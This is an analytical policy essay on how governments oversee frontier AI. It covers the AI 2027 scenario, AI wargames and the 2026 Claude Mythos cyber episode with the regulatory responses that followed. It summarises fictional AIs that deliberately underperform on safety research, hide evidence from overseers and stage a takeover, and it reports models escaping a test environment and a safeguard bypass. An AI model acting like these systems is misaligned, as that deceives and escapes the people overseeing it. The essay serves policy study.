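| October 2027 | Agent-4 may be working against its makers | They set up an Oversight Committee with the company |

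In January, a few dozen officials in the story already know what Agent-2 can do, ahead of the formal briefing, because OpenBrain wants good relations with the only part of government that could stop it. By February, AI has risen from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. But the President's advisers on AI are technology executives, who tell him that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. In August, far fewer people work on the danger of a rogue AI than on beating China.

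In *AI 2027*, officials learn about the AI's faults much later than its abilities. In September, tests show that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. OpenBrain's safety team writes a memo, which the public learns of only when a whistleblower gives it to the *New York Times*. The Oversight Committee votes about a month after the discovery. That would be quick for a government, but OpenBrain is by then making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so it can make more than four years' worth in a month.

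### The two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) has two endings, which diverge at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 predicts what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. The AIs on both sides later arrange a sham peace treaty, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

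In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. Their answers contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

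The President then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. As in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the state takes charge without buying the leading lab. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments choose none of them. They sign a treaty only in July 2028, after their AIs negotiate one. They also begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty.

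If two of the ten members voted differently, one ending of *AI 2027* would become the other. The institution has the same powers and evidence in both. In the race ending, the government appears to gain institutional control just as the company is losing technical control. The slowdown increases both kinds of control, but it gives ten to twenty executives and officials control of superintelligence. They have some checks on each other. For example, every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder to plot with its help. Congress has little say in either ending, though it issues subpoenas and, in the slowdown, pays some displaced workers.

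The story also contains a useful argument about real-world verification. Inspectors don't need to find every hidden chip, because research depends on computing power. A secret cluster with 5% of a country's former capacity could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. A short pause would therefore be easier to verify than Katzke and Futerman's critics might fear, though over a longer period the country that cheated more successfully would still gain an advantage.

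Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend the slowdown as a plan. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises their work but considers the race ending the only realistic one, and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Two parts of the slowdown look very convenient. Researchers turn a misaligned model into a well-behaved successor in about a month, and the heads of the trailing companies give up their computing power for nominal payments and places in the merged project, without suing. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 suggests that not every company would be so cooperative.

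### The story and the events of 2026

Events have already diverged from the scenario's account of the government. In the scenario, officials see a model with dangerous hacking skills at a private briefing in February 2027. Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos ten months earlier, in April 2026, and the White House began reviewing frontier models that year. Real officials therefore had more warning than the fictional ones and had to respond in public. The administration also renamed one of the agencies at the fictional briefing, changing the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI two months after the scenario came out.

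The first clear sign of trouble was also cruder than in the story. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked other companies, whereas Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre because it can gain more by keeping OpenBrain's trust. This doesn't refute the scenario, because Agent-4 is far more capable, and a weaker system may do openly what a stronger one would avoid. But governments received an obvious warning before the period in which, in the story, they argue over ambiguous evidence.

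China has behaved quite differently from its portrayal in AI 2027. In the scenario, it begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gathers almost half its AI computing power for a single collective led by the fictional company DeepCent. In reality, Chinese companies still compete with one another, and one of the country's largest AI data centres has only a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American one. The scenario doesn't have China steal an American model's weights until February 2027. So far, the public accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which doesn't require breaking into a lab.

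The technical predictions were closer, though somewhat early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

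In the story, progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counting from April 2025, it would last from about August 2027 to November 2028.

Kokotajlo and Lifland noted in *AI 2027* that the team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, although 2027 was the most likely single year. These dates have since moved in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo did not expect AI to replace a lab's software engineers until late 2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which he founded, brought his estimate forward to mid-2028.

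The largest revision came on 10 November. Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. In the scenario, an AI that can replace all human AI researchers arrives in August 2027, which now fits the whole team's forecast. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

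This revision relies heavily on one estimate for one company. METR estimates a twofold speed-up, and AI's 80% share of that, on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR's full range, from 1.3 to 3, gives AI a factor between 1.2 and 2.4. In the story, OpenBrain reaches about 1.25 in early 2026, so at the bottom of METR's range Anthropic would be more than half a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

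### Intelligence Rising

Exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, so the scenario isn't independent evidence that people in exercises behave realistically. Intelligence Rising is an older role-play about the same kind of race. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose which technologies to develop and which policies to adopt, and they can cooperate or work against each other. Facilitators decide the results of each move, and the teams then respond.

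Its designers described an early version in 2020, after two years of development. They had tried it at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants, and wanted both to train people who work on AI and to explore possible futures. A review in 2024 drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported several patterns:

- Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable.
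- Companies and their own governments often wanted different things.
- Players negotiated international agreements, but had trouble making them robust.
- Cybersecurity was critical to who could develop and keep advanced AI.
- Unexpected crises could change the direction of a game dramatically.

The agreements reveal more about real governments than the instability does, because the players themselves decide whether to negotiate. Facilitators decide what a race leads to, so the instability may partly reflect their beliefs. The agreements suggest that people in a race do look for a way out and then, like the diplomats in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, run into the commitment problem that Fearon described. However, the review relied on facilitators' accounts, and people tend to remember the most dramatic games best.

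### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, when it used them to study nuclear and cyber crises. In the AGI version, players form a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each scenario presents an urgent threat to American security or the economy that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Somebody playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out what the events mean and recommend a response.

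RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 two-hour game sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. They totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The number of sessions has since grown, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a global cyberattack. The players had to recommend a response while it was still unclear who or what was behind the attack. Such a crisis has looked less far-fetched since OpenAI's break-out. If a foreign government is responsible, the United States can threaten to retaliate, but a threat is no use against an AI running without anyone's permission. Officials who guessed wrong could attack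 a country that had nothing to do with it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses another exercise, on AI and biological threats, to identify capabilities that the US government could develop. They include ways to track proliferation, earlier warning of biological threats, and better intelligence and counterintelligence. The paper also proposes "playbooks" for how officials could use these capabilities in a crisis. Such recommendations are more practical than a prediction of what a president would do, and people outside the exercise can judge them on their merits.

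Serving officials have taken part in at least one exercise outside the United States. The Canadian think tank CIGI based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day event it ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business, and specialists from the government's foresight unit led two of the discussion groups. A day allows more discussion than RAND's two hours. Because the Privy Council Office helped run the event, some of the lessons also went directly to people who might have to brief ministers in a real crisis.

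### How much role-play can prove

The way a crisis is written determines much of what an exercise can find, and two features of RAND's exercises are likely to make governments look faster than they are. Players start when the problem has already reached a cabinet-level committee and finish when they have made a recommendation, so the format tests how officials decide but hardly tests how long they would take to notice a leap or carry out a response. Players also know that the exercise is about advanced AI, so they will probably suspect an AI sooner than real officials would if a power station failed.

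The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tried to choose scenarios more systematically. Its researchers began with 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI and built several futures from them, a method they compare to the scenarios used by climate scientists and the oil company Shell. This reduces the risk of rehearsing only one favoured scenario. The results still depend on which parameters are chosen, and a list drawn up before April 2025 could easily have missed a lab's own models attacking other companies.

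Players also differ from the people they represent. Someone playing a president doesn't risk losing an election or facing a lawsuit, and owes no favours to a lab's chief executive. People who volunteer for an exercise on AGI may already be unusually worried about it. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, since a player with nothing to lose may be bolder about attacking China but also more willing to shut down a profitable company. Real leaders may also change their minds during a crisis, as Kennedy and his advisers did several times over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, even with a large intelligence service to inform them.

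Small numbers of sessions make the results harder to interpret. If players made the same choice in all four sessions of an exercise, one could say with 95% confidence only that similar groups would make it at least 47% of the time. If they made it in 43 games out of 43, the figure would rise to 93%. Even then, the result would describe people who play such games, and running more sessions would not show whether cabinet members would choose the same way.

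Designers could get better evidence by changing one fact at a time. For example, they could run the same crisis with and without a law that makes labs report incidents, randomly assign groups to the two versions, and count how many act before the crisis gets worse. If the true rates of early action were 30% without the law and 60% with it, about 42 sessions of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, so this is feasible, but those sessions were spread across nine scenarios, with an average of fewer than six per scenario.

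Defenders of exercises can reply that they aren't meant as forecasts. RAND presents its games as a way to anticipate risks, test strategies and improve decisions in a crisis. *AI 2027* aims to be accurate, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors also compare it to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if the war never happens. An exercise can suggest that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, or that no plan for one exists. Lawyers and officials can then check whether this is true, even if the players were unrealistic. This is a good answer as long as players have only the powers of their real counterparts.

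Past exercises support the case for running them. From January to August 2019, the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China, with 12 states and officials from across the federal government. Its draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over which agency was in charge and warned of shortages of protective equipment and ventilators. Both problems appeared a few months later with Covid-19. The exercise found real weaknesses without predicting the virus, but the government had almost no time to fix them.

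More time would not necessarily have helped. In 1995 RAND ran "Day After" exercises on cyberattacks, and participants widely agreed that the federal government needed a single point of leadership in the Executive Office of the President. Presidents later appointed cybersecurity advisers, but Congress did not create the position of national cyber director until January 2021.

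## Claude Mythos and the first eight weeks, April to June 2026

In April 2026 the US government faced a cyber emergency like those RAND had rehearsed since the 1990s, although no attack had yet occurred. Anthropic told officials that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Financial regulators warned the largest American banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model publicly. President Trump signed an executive order 56 days later that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release.

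### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Over the preceding weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had been there for 27 years, in an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack.

The company had not trained Mythos to do this. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and engineers with no security training could use it. This makes early warning harder, because a lab can't tell a government when to expect a capability that the lab isn't trying to build.

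Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as much as possible before attackers had a similar model. Developers had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws.

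A company has a commercial interest in calling its model powerful, so outside tests matter here. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found further progress on self-contained hacking puzzles and a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared scores on about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. These results show that the jump was real and that it was clearest in the more dangerous work of building and carrying out attacks.

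Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, later told the chair of a parliamentary committee that success in simulations did not show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He said the best models were also expensive to run at scale and still struggled to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions, but he did not expect these limits to last.

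### Who knew before the public

Some of the launch partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so the capability existed by mid-March at the latest. Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about AI security and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The executives included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies.

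The government got most of its early knowledge from Anthropic. A source quoted in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026) said the company had briefed senior officials and industry figures on its own initiative. The short delay before the government noticed is therefore weak evidence of how well it can detect a leap.

### The meeting at the Treasury

On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), five attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not come, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. Many of the executives were in Washington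 for another meeting, which made it easier to gather them at short notice.

Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to understand the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled concern about the whole financial system rather than a political motive. The bankers might have suspected one because Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

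Officials and Anthropic gave different impressions of who controlled the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out", which implies that the government would decide when to release it. In its announcement, Anthropic made wider use of such models conditional on better safeguards, which it would develop itself.

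The warning seems to have had an effect. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that Wall Street banks were testing Mythos within a week. By mid-May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Access to the model probably mattered more than the meeting, because the banks had to know where the flaws were before they could fix them.

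### A warning with no record

The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises this in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). He argues that the warning may have created legal duties that nobody has defined.

If one of the five banks later suffers a serious breach, its shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring a red flag. They could do so because boards of companies incorporated in Delaware must maintain a system for noticing major risks and act on what it reveals. Investors could also complain that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive had heard about in person. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might call the bank's security unreasonable given what the bank knew. In each dispute,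 a court would have to reconstruct the warning from memories and press reports.

Shah proposes joint guidance from the Treasury, the banking regulators and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect critical American industries. It would cover four points:

- what evidence justifies calling a meeting, such as a credible assessment that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws;
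- who must attend, including the heads of major energy and healthcare organisations;
- a confidential written summary for those who came;
- a duty to pass the summary to the board's risk committee and document the response.

Regulators might object that written records can end up in court and restrict what they do next time. Shah answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which regulators can't correct. That answer is convincing for the summary, which officials could send a day or two later without delaying anything. The attendance rule could delay the meeting itself, because five bankers already in the same city can meet within hours, but the leaders of three industries probably can't.

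The proposal also does not say who would make the technical assessment. In April, officials relied heavily on the company that had built the model. Shah observes that the people most affected by the warning could not check its basis, but a written summary of the developer's account would not let them check it either. His guidance also would not require regulators to invite small banks, which were not represented at the April meeting.

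### Central banks abroad

Foreign supervisors started later. On 14 April, Bailey of the Bank of England said he thought he had woken up to the news the previous Friday, three days after the announcement, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday.

Finance ministers and central bankers then gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund. Most had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the conversation, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said she didn't think there was a governance framework for such models. Bailey asked when to write one,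 since acting too early might miss the target or distort the technology, and acting too late might leave things out of control.

In Britain, the Bank of England used an existing group of banks, regulators and the national cyber agency. On 22 April, fifteen days after the announcement, the group declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sounded more worried in a joint statement published by the FCA in mid-May. They warned that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become more exposed. But they said the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.

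By July, Bailey was asking whether the recovery standards for British financial firms were still adequate. He mentioned two possible improvements: the ability to rebuild a system from scratch in an isolated environment, and a minimal stand-in service for use during an outage. The group's April verdict therefore looks premature, unless "prepared" only meant that the industry had plans and people to work on the problem.

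The ECB also began with its usual methods. Its supervisors planned to raise the subject in their regular talks with banks, whereas the Americans had called an urgent meeting, according to Reuters' *ECB to warn bankers about new Anthropic model risks, source says* (2026). In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview published on 13 May, the senior supervisor Frank Elderson called Mythos a "game-changer", partly because it could analyse a software patch and work out how to attack systems that hadn't installed it in hours instead of weeks. He told banks to fix even minor flaws immediately, because leaving the patches for a later update would give attackers plenty of time to exploit what they revealed.

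Bailey explains the drawback of that advice in the letter. Even without an attack, the discovery of many flaws at once would force banks and their suppliers to change software much faster, and hurried changes cause errors and outages. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, an average of about 200 each, or 25 a week over eight weeks. The total depends on which software each partner examined, but a bank without automated testing would struggle to keep up.

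On 7 July the ECB gave banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks. Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, contrasts this with softer comments from the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England on the same day. The deadline fell seven months after Claude Mythos was announced, and the banks would still have to carry out their plans after that.

### Who was allowed to use it

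Anthropic, a private company, had to decide which institutions could use its model to defend themselves, and access within the US government was uneven. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps banks and power plants protect themselves, did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. The NSA was already using Mythos, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

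Other departments wanted access too. In mid-April the White House budget office told them it was preparing safeguards so that they could use a version of the model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026). Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei on 17 April. Axios reported that by the end of the month officials were drafting a way for the government to use the model despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

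The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) gives security and a possible shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic denied that computing power was a problem, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint".

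The security argument has some force. As an illustration, suppose that each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider misuse its access. The chance of at least one such failure among *n* organisations is

1 − 0.995^*n*,

which is 22% for 50 organisations, 45% for 120 and 63% for 200. However, most partners use Mythos through an online service, so a failure would usually expose an account that Anthropic could close, not the model weights. Excluding an organisation also has a cost, because flaws in its software stay hidden from the people who could fix them. Small banks can benefit when a shared supplier repairs its products, but they still need somebody to check the software they wrote themselves.

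Anthropic eventually expanded Project Glasswing by more than it had first planned. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reports that the company added about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with the US government and others. The document came 34 days after news of the White House's opposition.

Foreign governments had even less influence. Elderson complained in May that euro area banks had no access to the model and said that only organisations in the United States did. Britain's AI Security Institute had in fact tested it, but he was right that euro area banks were at a disadvantage. He told them that lack of access was no excuse for inaction and suggested that they use existing AI tools and watch what better-informed banks were doing.

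The European Commission tried to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and its officials were due in San Francisco for talks on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that a few days later the company offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though the two sides still had to agree on how to keep it secure.

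The Commission had two other sources of leverage. OpenAI had offered it access to a competing model, and from August it would have powers to enforce the EU's AI rules. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission would then make sure it could obtain Mythos if necessary. But those powers were little help in April, and by August Mythos might no longer be the best model.

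### Senator Warner's account

Congress responded to Mythos mostly by asking questions. At a confirmation hearing on 21 April, senators asked Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell at the Federal Reserve, about the model. He replied that the Fed should look ahead, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026).

The most alarming claim came on 11 June, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The four witnesses came from a trade association and three policy institutes, so none could speak for the NSA.

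Warner's words could mean that Mythos found flaws in those systems, that it got through their defences during a test, or that a foreign spy with a similar model could get in from outside. An unnamed official supported only the first reading, telling the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The NSA declined to comment.

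Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, also advised against taking the remark literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". The government was testing its own networks, and an outside attacker would probably first have to reach systems kept apart from the internet. Security practitioners in IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) also warned against hype, but still advised organisations to strengthen isolation and detection at once.

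More than 100 security experts and company leaders signed a letter calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter asked the administration to lift a restriction it had placed on Anthropic's newer models on 12 June. That request gave the signatories a reason to play down the danger, just as Warner's campaign for compulsory testing before release gave him a reason to stress it. If the signatories are right, the classified systems are less safe than Warner suggested, because other models could find the same flaws.

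The public still can't tell which account is most accurate. An independent body with security clearance could have examined the test and published a short statement saying whether the model found flaws, exploited them or both. Without such a statement, a senator's second-hand remark became the best-known evidence about how secure American secrets are.

### Fifty-six days

| Institution | Action | Days after 7 April | What it required |
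|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned five bank chiefs | 0 | Nothing in writing |
| Bank of Canada | Met major banks | 3 | Nothing announced |
| Bank of England's industry group | Declared the industry prepared | 15 | Nothing |
| British financial authorities | Issued a joint statement | 38 | No new expectations |
| US president | Signed an executive order | 56 | Voluntary review by developers |
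| ECB | Told banks to make plans | 91 | Plans within four months |

The lag from 7 April to 2 June was 56 days, about as long as Britain took to lock down after the WHO's declaration over Covid-19. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can do grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 56 days, or about 1.7 if Mythos had the capability a month before the announcement. The factor is higher still if the lag is measured to the first review under the order.

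The institutions that responded fastest already had a duty to protect the banks, employed people who knew each other, and could act without a new law. Central banks also acted first in the financial crisis and the early months of Covid-19. This pattern is encouraging for dangers that fall clearly within one regulator's remit. The response might have been slower if the model had been equally good at damaging hospitals or water systems, because no official has the same standing with every hospital that Powell had with five banks.

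Officials also moved quickly because they did the easiest things first. They could call a meeting without deciding who should have the model, how to test it or what banks must do. They later settled the harder question of access through private objections and negotiation, with no published criteria. A company that US officials liked less, or a foreign bank with no contacts in Washington, had no procedure for appealing.

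Anthropic kept technical control of Mythos during these weeks. It could decide who used the model, and there was no public sign that an attacker had obtained it. The government's control increased slightly. It appears to have delayed the wider release by about a month without a statute or a court order, but it relied on Anthropic's cooperation.

Neither kind of control covered other companies' models. On 16 April, nine days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was giving selected security organisations GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. While the White House was still arguing with Anthropic about adding 70 organisations, OpenAI also had a model of the same kind as Anthropic's, GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute had tested it before the end of the month, and Bailey later described it as another step change in cyber capability.

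## Washington's response from the June order to the Super Intelligence Force

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 offered every frontier lab the kind of early review that Anthropic had arranged for Mythos, and it gave the government no power to block a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its next model. The review process was not ready until August.

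### Executive Order 14409

The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them by size or cost. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA decides how well a model has to do on those tests to count as covered. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

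- ask officials whether a model it is working on is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials dislike what they find, they have to either persuade the developer to hold the model back or use some other law. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so the developer has no remedy under it.

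The tests measure only cyber skills, so a model that could help to design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the government's store of sensitive information about models could attract hackers. The order brought no new money. The Treasury had until 2 July to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but it had not specifically requested funds for one.

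The previous federal threshold applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can calculate that figure before training starts, but they can't predict a score on a secret test. However, as De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities. Testing for dangerous skills is therefore probably the better way to find dangerous models, though it makes planning harder for companies.

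### How the administration changed course

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. *White House calls AI giants to closed-door meeting* (Gao, 2026, in Yicai) reports that a White House plan in July 2025 called for cutting burdensome rules, and that an order that December targeted state laws on AI. The administration also considered using federal grants to make states stop enforcing those laws.

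Mythos weakened this opposition to regulation. By early May, officials had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People at the leading labs told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The administration was still divided, and *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (Axios, 2026) described a convoluted drafting process. Some people in Washington wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but Section 3(c) ruled that out.

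On paper, the June order was a modest change. The Congressional Research Service read it as broadly continuing a voluntary approach, with more attention to security and less to making AI systems behave well.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply.

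The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ABC News in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It warned that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter contained no findings to check its account against.

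The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after 19 days. Fable 5 went back on general sale, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. By then OpenAI had accepted limits too, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later.

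### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than ten companies sent representatives to the White House the next day to review it. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

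Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites them as saying that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This looks backwards, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Even the best defence, that the strongest open models are Chinese and an American review wouldn't reach them anyway, doesn't explain why American open models should be exempt.

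The framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents in which a model causes harm before its release. OpenAI's July break-out was such an incident, and it happened while officials were still writing the framework.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the rules secret "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). People in the industry told Semafor that companies that weren't at the meeting might stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

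De Mooy accepts that the government should review the most capable models before release and keep some of its methods classified. But she would have the rules name the hacking abilities that trigger a review. She cites export controls on encryption, where officials published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept their own assessments secret. She would also have developers automatically receive permission to release after the review unless the government invoked a specific legal power, and would give them written reasons and a right of appeal.

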